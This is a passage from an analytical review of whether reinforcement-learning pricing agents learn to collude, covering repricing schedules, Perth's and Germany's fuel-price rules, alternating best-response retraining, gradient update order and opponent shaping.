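The clustering score also measures how similar the sellers' reactions are, not whether those reactions punish price cuts. If all the trained sellers ignored price cuts, the score could still be high because their reactions would be alike. The sample reactions at *q* = 1 do show prices falling and then recovering. However, unlike Calvano and colleagues, Conjeaud and colleagues do not report whether the forced cut was unprofitable, so the case for genuine collusion is weaker here.

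The sellers that knew only the average price did not become competitive at low *q* either. Their index was still about 0.4, barely above that of random play. They learned neither to collude nor to undercut each other down to the Nash price.

### What the clocks cannot separate

Because *q* affects both moves and learning steps, the experiment cannot show which matters. Coupling might break down because a seller raises its price while its rival's is still low, or because the two sellers update their values at different moments, so the values drift apart. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter could let sellers reprice at separate times but update their values together, or the reverse.

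Lowering *q* also changes what the sellers learn from. When they reprice together, a seller's profit since its last change reflects one price of its own and one of its rival's. When they reprice separately, the rival may have changed its price several times over that period, so the profit reflects a mix of the rival's prices. Sellers that know only the average price can't separate those prices either. They may stop colluding because they can no longer tell what the rival did, rather than because of the timing itself.

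Even so, the experiment poses problems for all three positions. It supports the case against simultaneous learning most clearly for memoryless sellers, whose collusion nearly disappeared when they stopped repricing at the same time. But sellers that could see the rival's current price colluded at every value of *q*, so collusion does not require sellers to act and learn simultaneously.

Lower values of *q* did not produce more collusion for any of the three kinds of seller, as they should have if taking turns encouraged collusion more than setting prices simultaneously. However, the high prices at *q* = 0 among sellers that see the current price fit Maskin and Tirole's argument that a seller can respond to a price cut while it is still in force. The experiment cannot test alternating training, because neither seller holds its strategy fixed while the other learns.

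The last column of the table supports the view that the schedule is secondary, because the outcome there ranges from near-competition to strong collusion depending on what the sellers observe. Memoryless sellers are the exception, because their prices depended on *q* even though they observed nothing about their rival and explored in the same way at every value of *q*.

### Perth's once-a-day rule

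Conjeaud and colleagues apply their findings to FuelWatch, a petrol-pricing law in Western Australia. Since January 2001, stations have had to submit the next day's price by 2 pm and keep it for 24 hours from 6 am, according to the Parliament of Australia's *FuelWatch in Western Australia* (2008). The government publishes the prices, so each station can see what its rivals have charged, but it must choose its next price without knowing theirs, which corresponds to *q* = 1. Conjeaud and colleagues write that the academic consensus points to higher prices and tacit collusion under the rule, and they present their results as another argument against it.

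The studies they cite only partly support this. Wang (2009), in *(Mixed) Strategy in Oligopoly Pricing*, compared prices before and after the law and found Edgeworth cycles in both periods. According to Houde's (2010) summary, stations coordinated their price increases closely when they could choose their own timing, but under the law they behaved as if each was waiting for another to go first. The law seems to have made coordination harder, at least initially.

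In *Learning to coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2016) tracked every station in Perth, the state capital, from 2001 to 2015. The average retail margin was about 5 cents a litre before 2010 and 10 cents afterwards. Some of this increase was nationwide, but Perth's margins still rose by 3.65 cents, or 74 percent, relative to those in other large Australian cities. The rule had been in force for nine years by 2010, so it cannot explain the increase by itself.

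Byrne and de Roos attribute the change to BP, the largest chain. In early 2009, BP twice had most of its stations cut prices by exactly 2 cents a day for a week or two, then stopped. Two rivals quickly followed. A price war with another chain, Caltex, interrupted the process, but in 2010 the big chains settled into a routine of raising prices by 15 to 20 cents every Thursday and cutting them by 2 cents on each of the next six days. Byrne and de Roos consider this tacit collusion, although they cannot rule out secret phone calls. Adams (2025), in *Impact of Post and Hold Regulation on Retail Petroleum Prices*, also concludes that the margins between 2009 and 2012 were inconsistent with non-collusive pricing. Both studies cover only years when the rule was in force, so neither shows what would have happened without it.

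The Perth evidence does not clearly support the turn-taking theory either. Wang finds that Maskin and Tirole's model describes the price cycles well, both before and under the law. But *Gasoline Price Cycles Under Discrete Time Pricing* points out that Perth's stations change their prices almost every day. The model assumes that each firm holds its price while a rival responds to it, and none of the stations does this.

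Melbourne is a more informative comparison, because stations there could change prices whenever they liked. The big retailers shared near-live price data through a private platform. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, the economist David Byrne found that their margins rose by about 30 percent between 2007 and 2013. They took roughly five years to settle on a stable arrangement, partly because they fought over how many hours a smaller chain could wait before following a price increase. Byrne and de Roos (2019) report in *Learning to Coordinate* that the transition in Perth took three years. Byrne argues that Perth was faster because the daily rule left retailers no hours to bargain over.

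This evidence suggests that joint repricing may speed up coordination, but that retailers that can see each other's current prices can coordinate without it. The simulation produced a similar result, but the similarity could be a coincidence, because revenue management staff rather than programs set the prices in Melbourne, and people can recognise a signal such as BP's 2-cent cuts far sooner than a Q-learner can.

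Conjeaud and colleagues also suggest denying pricing programs access to rivals' current prices. Something similar happened in Australia, where one retailer lost access to live price data under a legal settlement while the others kept it. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that competition weakened and margins rose. A retailer that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot respond to them quickly, which commits it to its own price, much like the slow seller in Brown and MacKay's model. Both sellers in the simulation had the same information, so it did not test what happens when only one cannot see its rival's prices.

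### Germany before the noon rule

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes to a public database almost as they happen, but until 2026 they could reprice at any time. Conjeaud and colleagues contrast this system with FuelWatch and cite *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) for the German system's pro-competitive effects.

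However, their own simulation gives no reason to attribute those effects to timing. German stations could see each other's current prices, and sellers with that information colluded in the simulation even when they never repriced together. *Whom to inform about prices?* (2023), an earlier version of the same study, instead offers the explanation that publishing prices lowers them most when few customers were well informed beforehand. Byrne and de Roos found that at most 1 percent of households in Perth used the FuelWatch website. If German drivers used the price data more, that could explain the difference without any effect from the timing of repricing.

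Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied its effect in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they treated sudden changes in a station's pricing behaviour as signs of adoption. Because stations may adopt software for reasons that also affect their margins, the researchers used adoption by the brand's headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

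Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. This counts against the idea that the software only helped stations estimate demand, since a local monopolist would have gained from that too. An earlier version of the paper by Assad, Clark and colleagues reports that in markets with two stations, margins did not change when one station adopted the software and rose by 28 percent when both did.

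That pattern fits the concern about agents learning at the same time. It is also evidence against a simple reading of Xu's result, in which a single learner raises prices by adapting to a rival's fixed rule, although a station run by people may not follow a fixed rule. But adoption dates show only when stations started using the software, not whether the programs kept learning afterward or how often they updated. A common supplier could also produce the pattern, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses the possibility that such a supplier might coordinate its customers' prices. The stations could reprice at different times and see each other's current prices, so the result is at least consistent with the simulation's finding that collusion is possible under those conditions.

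### Germany after the noon rule

On 1 April 2026, Germany began allowing stations to raise prices only once a day, at noon, though they can still cut them at any time. Before the rule, prices went through seven or eight cycles a day. The database remained in place, so this change isolates timing better than the comparison between countries does.

Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?*, compared margins at about 15,000 stations in the two weeks before and after the change. Petrol margins rose by about 6 cents a litre. They found no statistically significant change for diesel, whose margins were already fluctuating widely. The rule covered the whole country, so there was no control group, and it took effect during an energy crisis caused by the war in Iran, just before Easter. In September, Autohaus' *12-Uhr-Regel* and ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel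 an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026) still reported that the hoped-for fall in prices had not happened, and the upper house of parliament had begun to consider abolishing the rule.

Higher margins under the noon rule can arise without collusion. A station that can lower its price later but cannot raise it again until the next day has a reason to start high, whatever its rivals do. Denter's *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* (2026) models strategic pricing under the rule, without learning algorithms, and shows that the rule can raise average prices.

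Austria has had a similar rule since 2011. Denter cites a 2021 study as finding that the rule lowered prices, especially for petrol, while Jung and colleagues cite the same study as showing no clear effect. Austria's public listings include only the cheaper half of stations, which gives stations a reason to cut prices that German stations don't have.

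## Whether collusion survives when one agent is retrained

The repricing clocks and the fuel-price rules changed the timing of sellers' pricing decisions, so we cannot learn from them what happens when one seller stops learning while the other finds its best response, as in alternating best response. This procedure can be used to train agents, which take turns until neither changes its strategy. A single turn can also test whether a colluding agent's strategy is a best response to its partner's. If the agent earns more after retraining against its frozen partner, its original strategy was not a best response.

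### Three resting points

*Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Usui and Ueda, 2021) analyses the training method. Both players remember only the last round, so a strategy consists of four instructions, one for each pair of prices the players could have charged in that round. There are 2⁴ = 16 deterministic strategies.

If a strategy is the best reply to itself, two players that both use it will never change it. Usui and Ueda check all 16 strategies and find that only three can meet this condition over a range of discount factors: always defecting, win-stay-lose-shift, and Grim, which prices high until someone prices low and then prices low forever. Tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last price, is not among them. The bottom row of the table gives the conditions for the two-price market.

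| Last round (own price, rival's price) | Always defect | Grim | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high, high | low | high | high | high |
| high, low | low | low | low | low |
| low, high | low | low | low | high |
| low, low | low | low | high | low |
| Best reply to itself? | always | if δ > 1/3 | if δ > 1/2 | no, except for a tie at δ = 1/3 |

With T for the payoff from undercutting, R for mutual high pricing and P for mutual low pricing, the general conditions are

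$$\text{Grim: } \delta > \frac{T-R}{T-P} \qquad\qquad \text{win-stay, lose-shift: } \delta > \frac{T-R}{R-P}$$

In the two-price market, the thresholds are 1/3 for grim and 1/2 for win-stay, lose-shift. Grim requires less patience because its punishment never ends, while win-stay, lose-shift punishes a price cut for only one round.

If undercutting paid 5 instead of 4, a seller that undercut a rival playing win-stay, lose-shift would gain 2 immediately and lose 2 in the next round. Any discounting would make the later loss smaller than the gain, so win-stay, lose-shift would never be stable. Grim would still be stable if δ is above 1/2. A modest increase in the payoff from undercutting therefore eliminates the forgiving strategy and leaves grim, under which a single mistaken price cut ends the high prices for good.

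### How tit-for-tat unravels

Suppose seller B starts with tit-for-tat in the two-price market and δ is 0.95. Seller A learns first, and its best reply is to price high in every situation. A has no reason to retaliate against B's low prices, because they only copy its own and matching them would prolong the price war. B then learns against a rival that always prices high, so it learns to always price low. A's best reply is then to price low too, and neither seller changes again.

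| Turn | Seller A | Seller B | A's profit per round | B's profit per round | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A learns | always high | tit-for-tat | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2: B learns | always high | always low | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 3: A learns | always low | always low | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The appendix to Usui and Ueda's paper confirms the first step for any δ above 1/3. Below that, A's best reply is always to price low. If the payoff from undercutting were 5, a learner with a δ between 1/4 and 2/3 would instead alternate between high and low prices. B's best reply would then be to price low throughout, so the process would still end in competition.

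Collusion breaks down in this way only if learning is thorough. While both sellers price high, A would earn the same 3 per round with tit-for-tat, Grim or win-stay, lose-shift as it does by always pricing high, because these strategies differ only after a price cut. If A stopped exploring too soon and settled on Grim, B's best reply would also be Grim, and prices would stay high.

In the two-price market, one can work out by hand where the process leads from each possible starting strategy, though Usui and Ueda do not do so. At a δ of 0.95, 13 of the 16 starting strategies lead to permanent low prices by the fourth turn at the latest. Grim and win-stay, lose-shift do not change. The last starting strategy is the opposite of win-stay, lose-shift, so a seller using it prices low after the two prices matched and high after they differed. Its rival can undercut it indefinitely, and the best strategy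 for doing so is win-stay, lose-shift. When the exploited seller's turn comes, its best reply is also win-stay, lose-shift, and both end up pricing high.

If a seller's initial strategy is to always price low, alternating best response never leads to collusion, because the other seller's only best reply is to price low as well. In self-play, both sellers change strategy at once, so they can move from always pricing low to win-stay, lose-shift.

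Usui and Ueda simulated one turn of this process by training a Q-learner against a frozen opponent. The payoffs were 6 for undercutting, 4 for mutual high pricing, 1 for mutual low pricing and 0 for being undercut. Against win-stay, lose-shift, the learner adopted the same strategy at a discount factor of 0.9 and always defected at 0.2, both as predicted. Against Grim, it adopted Grim at 0.9, as predicted, but also at 0.2, where always defecting would have earned more.

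The learner missed the better strategy because it could undercut a high-pricing Grim opponent only once. Its estimate of the value of undercutting started at 0, and one trial at a learning rate of 0.2 raised it to 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, but the true value was 6.25. When Usui and Ueda made the opponent choose the wrong action 1 percent of the time, high prices could resume after a cut, and the learner found the better strategy. Retraining can therefore miss a profitable price cut if the learner can try it only once against the frozen opponent.

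### Retraining one of two colluding sellers

Courthoud applied the test to pairs of Q-learners that had already learned to charge high prices. Some sellers saw both prices from the last round, as in the Calvano experiment, while "blind" sellers saw only their own. The blind sellers competed in a market with closer substitutes and five possible prices. Their final prices, averaged over 100 simulations, were closer to the monopoly price than to the Nash price.

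The blind sellers kept prices high by punishing themselves. Late in training, a seller that cut its price by chance would then follow its table and cut further, so it associated the first cut with the poor profits that followed. It could discover that it should have stayed at the first, more profitable price only by exploring twice in a row, which happens at most once in about 10,000 rounds at an exploration rate of 1 percent.

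A blind rival cannot respond to a price cut, so a seller that resumes extensive exploration can learn to undercut it without penalty. After retraining, both the blind sellers and those that could see both prices earned more, although the frozen partners of the sighted sellers retaliated against simple undercutting and the profitable strategy was more complicated. Courthoud reports that the new strategies were usually more competitive than the old ones. As a control, Courthoud retrained a seller against a rival that always charged the Nash price, and the seller found nothing better than its competitive strategy.

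Courthoud concludes that learning at the same time is a crucial ingredient of collusion. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that the collusive strategies these sellers had learned together did not survive when one seller was fully retrained against the other, whose strategy was frozen. The experiment stops there, so it shows one seller exploiting the other rather than a return to competition. If the frozen seller had been retrained next, it might have lowered its prices or learned a better punishment.

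The control also does not show that the test separates collusion from competition in general, because by definition no seller can profitably depart from the Nash price when its rival always charges it. A harder control would be a pair whose collusion is an equilibrium, such as two sellers using Grim. They could charge the monopoly price forever and pass the test, because retraining either one would not raise its profit. A seller that charged too much by mistake would fail the test without colluding with anyone. The test detects strategies that a rival can exploit, which only partly overlap with collusive ones.

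Courthoud also acknowledges that no regulator could realistically make firms retrain their software while their competitors' programs stayed unchanged. Courthoud instead used one seller's own records to estimate how its rival would react. Courthoud based the estimate for each combination of past and new prices on the most recent time the seller had tried it, then calculated the seller's best strategy from these estimates. In both kinds of colluding pair, the recalculated strategy was more competitive, and against a Nash-pricing rival it was unchanged. Profits seemed to rise for the blind sellers, though the results were noisy, but did not rise significantly for those that saw both prices. A firm's records may therefore reveal that its program is not competing even when they contain too little data to show how to exploit its rival.

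### How close the learned strategies are to best responses

Usui and Ueda show that some collusive strategies survive retraining, while Courthoud shows that the strategies Q-learners acquired by training together did not. Both results can hold because agents that learn together don't necessarily end up playing best responses to each other. Each agent learns mostly about situations that come up in their joint play, and it learns from a rival whose strategy is still changing. It also stops exploring before it has tested every alternative against the rival's final strategy.

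Best-response checks in the 2020 Calvano experiment suggested that the sellers lost little by not playing a best response, an average of 0.2 percent along the path of play. About half of all sessions ended in equilibrium. The share was 69 percent among sessions that settled on one common price and 2.5 percent among those that cycled through three or more prices. The sellers' strategies were very rarely optimal in every situation, including those that never arose, but the average loss across all situations was still only 1.8 percent. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a clever opponent could do little to exploit the trained sellers.

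A later audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, contradicts this. It confirms that cutting the price for one round was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, but finds that the best possible strategy against each frozen partner raised profit by an average of 17.5 percent. In the one-round test, a seller is forced to cut its price and then resumes its learned strategy, including any further price cuts that hurt it. A seller free to choose its whole response can avoid those later cuts and look for weaknesses in its partner's strategy.

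The small loss in the original check is harder to explain, because that check was also meant to compare each strategy with the best response. Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations, which may mean they held the seller's later behaviour fixed while varying one price. The simulations may also have differed in other ways. Courthoud's results support the audit, since sellers giving up only 0.2 percent would have had little to gain from retraining.

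Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, show with a simple example how a forced price cut can mislead. Two sellers use these strategies:

| Last round (own price, rival's price) | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| high, high | high | high |
| high, low | high | low |
| low, high | low | high |
| low, low | high | high |

Sellers A and B both price high until a researcher forces A to cut its price. In the next round both price low, and then both return to the high price. In the two-price market, A earns 4 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, so the cut is unprofitable if the discount factor δ is above 1/2. A would never respond if B priced low forever, even though the pattern looks like punishment. At a δ of 0.95, pricing low forever would raise B's discounted profit from 60 to 80. Retraining B would expose this weakness, as would forcing B to cut its price. Retraining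 A would not, because A's strategy is already a best response to B's, so testing only one seller can miss the problem.

To find out how common such pairs are, den Boer and colleagues simplified the Calvano market to two prices, the Nash price and the monopoly price. They checked all 256 possible pairs of strategies and found only the three equilibria that Usui and Ueda had identified, so in this market the two sellers use the same strategy in every equilibrium. They then trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learners.

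| Final pair of strategies | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Both use win-stay, lose-shift | 41% |
| Both use Grim | 2.4% |
| Both always price low | 3.6% |
| Not an equilibrium | about 53% |

Both sellers charged the monopoly price about 75 percent of the time. Even if every Grim and win-stay, lose-shift pair always charged it, those pairs would account for only about 43 of the 75 percentage points. So at least two-fifths of the joint monopoly pricing came from pairs in which one seller could have found a better strategy through retraining.

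Den Boer and colleagues take this as evidence that Q-learners do not "systematically" learn to collude, by which they mean with probability one, a demanding standard. If each seller had picked one of the 16 strategies at random, both would have used win-stay, lose-shift in only one pair in 256. Sellers that learned together reached a collusive equilibrium about a hundred times as often.

### Whether the sellers must start together

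According to the published version of *Artificial Collusion*, collusion in these experiments depends on competitors using the same Q-learning algorithm with the same settings and prices, and starting it at the same moment. The paper argues that this much synchronization suggests that competitors would need an explicit cartel agreement.

Simulations by den Boer and colleagues show why learning at similar times might matter. At a discount factor of 0.95, win-stay, lose-shift is not an equilibrium until the exploration rate falls below about 29 percent, because a rival that often picks prices at random cannot reliably reward a high price. After that, both sellers have to discover at about the same time that staying at the high price is profitable. If only one does, the other undercuts it, and the first seller's estimate of the high price's value falls again. The chance that both explore the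 high price in the same round drops from about 2 percent when the equilibrium first appears to less than 0.01 percent later in training.

But the evidence does not support the strong claim that collusion needs identical programs and a common start. Both Xu's Q-learners and the memoryless learners that Douglas and colleagues studied could collude when they learned in the same period but started at different times. Den Boer and colleagues themselves expected that firms could choose their learning and exploration rates independently without changing the results much. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports that differences in pricing technology can even increase collusion.

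The criticism is stronger if it concerns whether firms would keep using the algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues matched Q-learning with the no-regret algorithm Exp3. They measured an index like the collusion index, but over the sellers' whole discounted profits, including those earned while learning. At a discount factor of 0.9999, the results for each seller were:

| Seller's algorithm | Rival uses Exp3 | Rival uses Q-learning |
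|---|---|---|
| Exp3 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Q-learning | 0.26 | 0.49 |

The choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma. A firm earns more with Exp3 whatever its rival uses, but both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning than if both used Exp3. Switching algorithms is a different kind of retraining, because the firm replaces its learning method as well as its strategy.

However, the Q-learners that Exp3 beat were still choosing prices at random about 71 percent of the time when the comparison ended after 84,516 rounds. Two sellers that always priced at random would score about 0.50. The result shows that learning by this method sacrifices profit, but not that Exp3 would beat a pair that had finished learning to collude.

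The cost matters because training takes so long. The Calvano sellers needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, but at a discount factor of 0.95, all profits after round 165 add less than 0.1 percent to a firm's discounted total. Firms could avoid this cost by training their programs in a simulation, but the simulation would have to resemble a market whose demand they do not yet know. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang also object to the long learning periods and identical sellers in these studies, and instead model firms that choose among policies trained in advance.

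### Collusion from faster learners

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested whether a more modern algorithm, soft actor-critic, could learn to collude sooner. It uses one neural network to estimate the value of each price and another to choose prices. Observing one price also changes its estimates for similar prices, so it does not have to try every price separately. It learns from batches of stored experience and can explore more in situations it knows less well.

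Two such sellers learned simultaneously in the standard market. In some runs they reached prices above the competitive level, supported by punishment, within about 50,000 rounds, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. If they repriced every hour, 50,000 rounds would still take almost six years. The collusion index ranged from 0.10 to 0.60 over 100 runs and averaged about 0.30, below the score of about 0.40 that sellers pricing at random would get in this market. The sellers learned faster than those in the Calvano experiment but colluded much less.

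Frick froze the sellers' strategies and forced one seller to undercut its rival for one round. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of the tests. In those cases, the rival punished the cut for about one round, and prices then climbed back. When the seller repeated these unprofitable cuts for five rounds, 83 percent of them remained unprofitable. Frick describes the successful runs as mutual best responses.

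This is too strong a conclusion from tests of short price cuts. The audit of Q-learners found an average gain of 17.5 percent from better strategies, even though one-round cuts were almost never profitable. Each of Frick's tests also covers only one seller, and both sellers must pass for their strategies to be mutual best responses. Passing is not in itself a sign of collusion. After 10,000 rounds, when prices were still close to the Nash price and undercutting could gain little, price cuts were also unprofitable in 41 percent of the tests.

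The profitable price cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent, partly because Frick averaged the gain over 100 rounds. A cut that raised profit by 2 percent in one round and went unpunished would count as a gain of 0.02 percent, but a seller that could repeat it in every round would gain the full 2 percent. The five-round test only partly addresses this problem. Retraining one seller to completion would show whether the faster learners have found collusion that lasts or only strategies that deter brief price cuts.

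### What repeated retraining leaves in place

Alternating best response eliminates high prices that depend on a seller overlooking a better strategy. It ends memoryless coupling and rules out the self-punishment of Courthoud's blind sellers. But if a pair has reached Grim or win-stay, lose-shift and the sellers are patient enough, retraining leaves the collusion in place.

Ueda (2021), in *Memory-two strategies forming symmetric mutual reinforcement learning equilibrium in repeated prisoners' dilemma*, proves that a resting point of alternating best response remains one when both agents can remember more rounds. If a rival reacts only to the last round, knowing what happened earlier does not help an agent predict the rival's next price. A longer memory can also create new resting points. Among the 65,536 deterministic strategies with a memory of two rounds, Ueda identifies three more that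 are best replies to themselves.

It is unclear how often real pricing programs would end up at such a resting point. The count of 13 out of 16 starting strategies weights each equally, but in the den Boer simulations, simultaneous learning had already brought 41 percent of pairs to win-stay, lose-shift before any retraining. Training the agents in turns from a competitive start is therefore much safer than switching to turns after they have learned together. With 15 prices there are far more strategies, and neither Courthoud nor the audit kept retraining both sellers until their strategies stopped changing.

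Pairing a seller with a rival it did not train with is a different test from retraining its original rival, because the new rival has not learned to exploit it. Eschenbaum and colleagues found that collusion broke down outside the training environment because the strategies were overfitted to the original rival. However, two sellers that both use win-stay, lose-shift would cooperate even if they had not trained together.

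Removing collusion that is a true equilibrium requires changing something other than the order of learning. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* proposes CURB, which adds a penalty to an agent's learning rule, designed to keep learning from settling on collusion sustained by threats. This would address the cases that retraining cannot, but a firm would have to accept a program that deliberately gives up some profitable strategies.

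## Whether the order and speed of gradient updates change the outcome

Retraining one seller to completion while the other stays frozen is alternating training with the longest possible turns. The shortest turn is a single small gradient step, which is how programmers often train neural networks against each other. With steps this small, we can calculate exactly what changes when the agents take turns, when one learns faster than the other, or when one anticipates the other's learning.

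### A game with nothing to collude over

Suppose one player chooses a number *x* and wants the product *xy* to be as small as possible, while the other chooses *y* and wants it to be as large as possible. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0. With a step size of η, the new values *x′* and *y′* are

$$\text{simultaneous: } x' = x - \eta y,\;\; y' = y + \eta x \qquad\qquad \text{alternating: } x' = x - \eta y,\;\; y' = y + \eta x'$$

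The only difference is that the second player in the alternating version responds to the first player's new value. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) shows that each simultaneous update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + η², where η is the step size. At η = 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 updates. Alternating updates keep *x*² + *y*² − η*xy* constant, where *x* and *y* are the players' values. At the same step size, players that start at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 therefore keep circling the equilibrium at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03.

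The players circle the equilibrium under both schedules. A simultaneous update moves them along a tangent to the circle, so they end up slightly outside it. In an alternating update, the second player's step corrects for the first player's.

Updates that circle the equilibrium still do not converge to it. Zhang and Yu (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games*, worked out when several refinements of the gradient method converge to the equilibrium in bilinear zero-sum games. One refinement, momentum, adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one. With momentum, simultaneous updates never converge, and alternating updates can converge only if at least one player's fraction is negative, so that the player's step partly reverses the previous one.

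Taking turns also limits regret. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019), in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*, prove that if an agent starts at $x_0$ and takes alternating gradient steps, its regret for not having always played $x^*$ is at most

$$\frac{(x^* - x_0)^2}{\eta}$$

however long the game lasts and however the opponent updates. The result therefore extends to games that are not zero-sum. It favours competition if anything, since a seller in the two-price market regrets every round in which it priced high. But the theorem lets strategies grow without limit, whereas the probability of pricing high cannot exceed 1.

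*On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (Nguyen, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest case in which the order of updates decides the outcome. In regret matching, a player keeps a running total of how much more each action would have earned, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. Developers of strong poker programs have long used alternating updates with such methods because alternating worked better in practice. Nguyen and colleagues study a version that adds half of the latest regret as a forecast of the next one.

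Their example is rock-paper-scissors with a fourth action that always loses. Two players that alternate updates converge to the equilibrium, in which each chooses rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, but two that update simultaneously never do. In the long run, the amounts the simultaneous players could each gain by switching alone to a best reply add up to at least 0.58 per round, where an ordinary win is worth 1.

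The simultaneous players fail because the game is symmetric and they start out identical, so they always have the same totals and the same strategy. The fourth action serves only to push them off the equilibrium in the first round. Coupled Q-learners stay in step in much the same way, but these players cannot profit from it because a zero-sum game offers no joint gain to collude over. These results therefore concern whether learning settles down and don't address whether it leads to high prices.

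### What one alternating step changes

To find out about prices, we need games in which both players can gain. Suppose the players have strategies *x* and *y* and payoffs $V_1$ and $V_2$, and the first player updates first. The second player's alternating step is then

$$y' = y + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial y}\!\left(x + \eta\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial x},\; y\right) \;\approx\; y + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial y} + \eta^2\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial x}$$

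Without the last term, this is the simultaneous step. That term is proportional to the square of the step size, so it is small when the steps are small. It also has the slope of the first player's payoff as a factor, so it is zero when the first player's update is zero.

Alternating and simultaneous updates have the same resting points, because if the first player stays where it is, the second faces the same *x* whether it updates after the first or at the same time. This also holds at the edge of the allowed range, for instance when a program cuts off any step that would make a price negative.

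In the Hansen market, where the Nash price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80, the choice between simultaneous and alternating updates makes little difference. Seller 1's profit has a slope of $0.48 - 1.8p_1 + 0.6p_2$. If both sellers start at 0.80 and take simultaneous steps of size 0.1, both cut their price to 0.752. If they alternate, seller 1 cuts to 0.752 and seller 2 then cuts to 0.749 in response. Both prices continue down to 0.40 under either schedule.

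The order matters more when the steps are large. At a step size of 1, sellers that start with prices of 0.41 and 0.39 and update simultaneously move to 0.386 and 0.414. Both overshoot the Nash price, and the gap between them grows from 2 cents to 2.8. It keeps growing by 40% every round. If the sellers alternate at the same step size, the fluctuations die out. In this market, simultaneous updates are stable up to a step size of about 0.83 and alternating updates up to about 1.11.

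The order can also determine which of several resting points the agents reach. Suppose two agents each choose a number between −1 and 1, and both earn the product of the two numbers. They do best if both choose 1 or both choose −1. If they start at 0.51 and −0.50 and update simultaneously with a step size of 0.1, both end up at 1. If the first agent updates before the second, both end up at −1, because the second agent responds to a number that has already moved towards its own.

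Feng, Fujii and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Heavy Ball Momentum in Min-Max Games*, find a similar pattern in a wide class of zero-sum games. In their continuous-time model, alternating and simultaneous updates differ by a term proportional to the step size. Alternating updates generally converge faster when the players' choices strongly affect each other.

These effects don't give either schedule a high-price resting point that the other lacks. The order of updates can change whether exact gradient learners settle and which existing resting point they reach. Longer turns cannot add resting points, but they can remove them, because a strategy that no small change would improve may still be worse than a very different one. The schedule has no effect in the memoryless two-price market because the extra term is zero everywhere there.

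### Learning that anticipates the other's learning

An agent can create new resting points if it accounts for how its own strategy affects what the other agent will learn. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The best-known method is LOLA, from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017).

An ordinary gradient learner, which they call naive, treats the other agent's strategy as fixed. A LOLA agent instead considers what it will earn after the other agent has taken one naive step. If that step has size η, this payoff is

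$$V_1\!\left(x,\; y + \eta\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial y}\right) \;\approx\; V_1(x,y) + \eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial y}$$

To find out which way to move, the agent differentiates this with respect to its own strategy *x*:

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial x} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,\frac{\partial V_2}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial^2 V_1}{\partial x\,\partial y}}_{\text{anticipation}} \;+\; \underbrace{\eta\,\frac{\partial^2 V_2}{\partial x\,\partial y}\,\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial y}}_{\text{shaping}}$$

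The anticipation term adjusts for the other agent's next update. It has the same form as the extra term in an alternating step, and both disappear when the other agent's gradient is zero. The shaping term multiplies the agent's effect on the other's update by what the agent gains when the other moves. The original LOLA rule drops the anticipation term and keeps the shaping term.

At a Nash equilibrium, a small change in an agent's own strategy has no first-order effect on its payoff, but a small change in the other agent's strategy usually does. For example, a seller at the Nash price would still gain if its rival charged more. The shaping term is therefore not zero at the equilibrium, and the agent moves away from it.

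In the Hansen market, a naive step of size 5/9 takes a seller all the way to its most profitable reply. The table shows where prices settle if the sellers using the original LOLA rule assume their rival takes steps of this size. All the sellers are memoryless and update simultaneously.

| Learners | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
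| Both naive | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Seller 1 shapes, seller 2 is naive | 0.457 | 0.419 | 0.146 | 0.158 |
| Both shape | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0.161 | 0.161 |

A single shaping seller ends up charging 0.457, the same price as the slow seller that leads a faster rival in the same market. Two shaping sellers reach a collusion index of 0.36 without punishment. Each raises its price because it expects its rival to learn to charge more in response.

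In the memoryless two-price market, shaping has no effect. A seller that prices high more often does not reduce its rival's gain from undercutting, so it cannot influence what its rival learns. If the sellers have memory, a seller can influence its rival's learning, because its response to the rival's last price affects how much the rival gains from undercutting.

### Shaping in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

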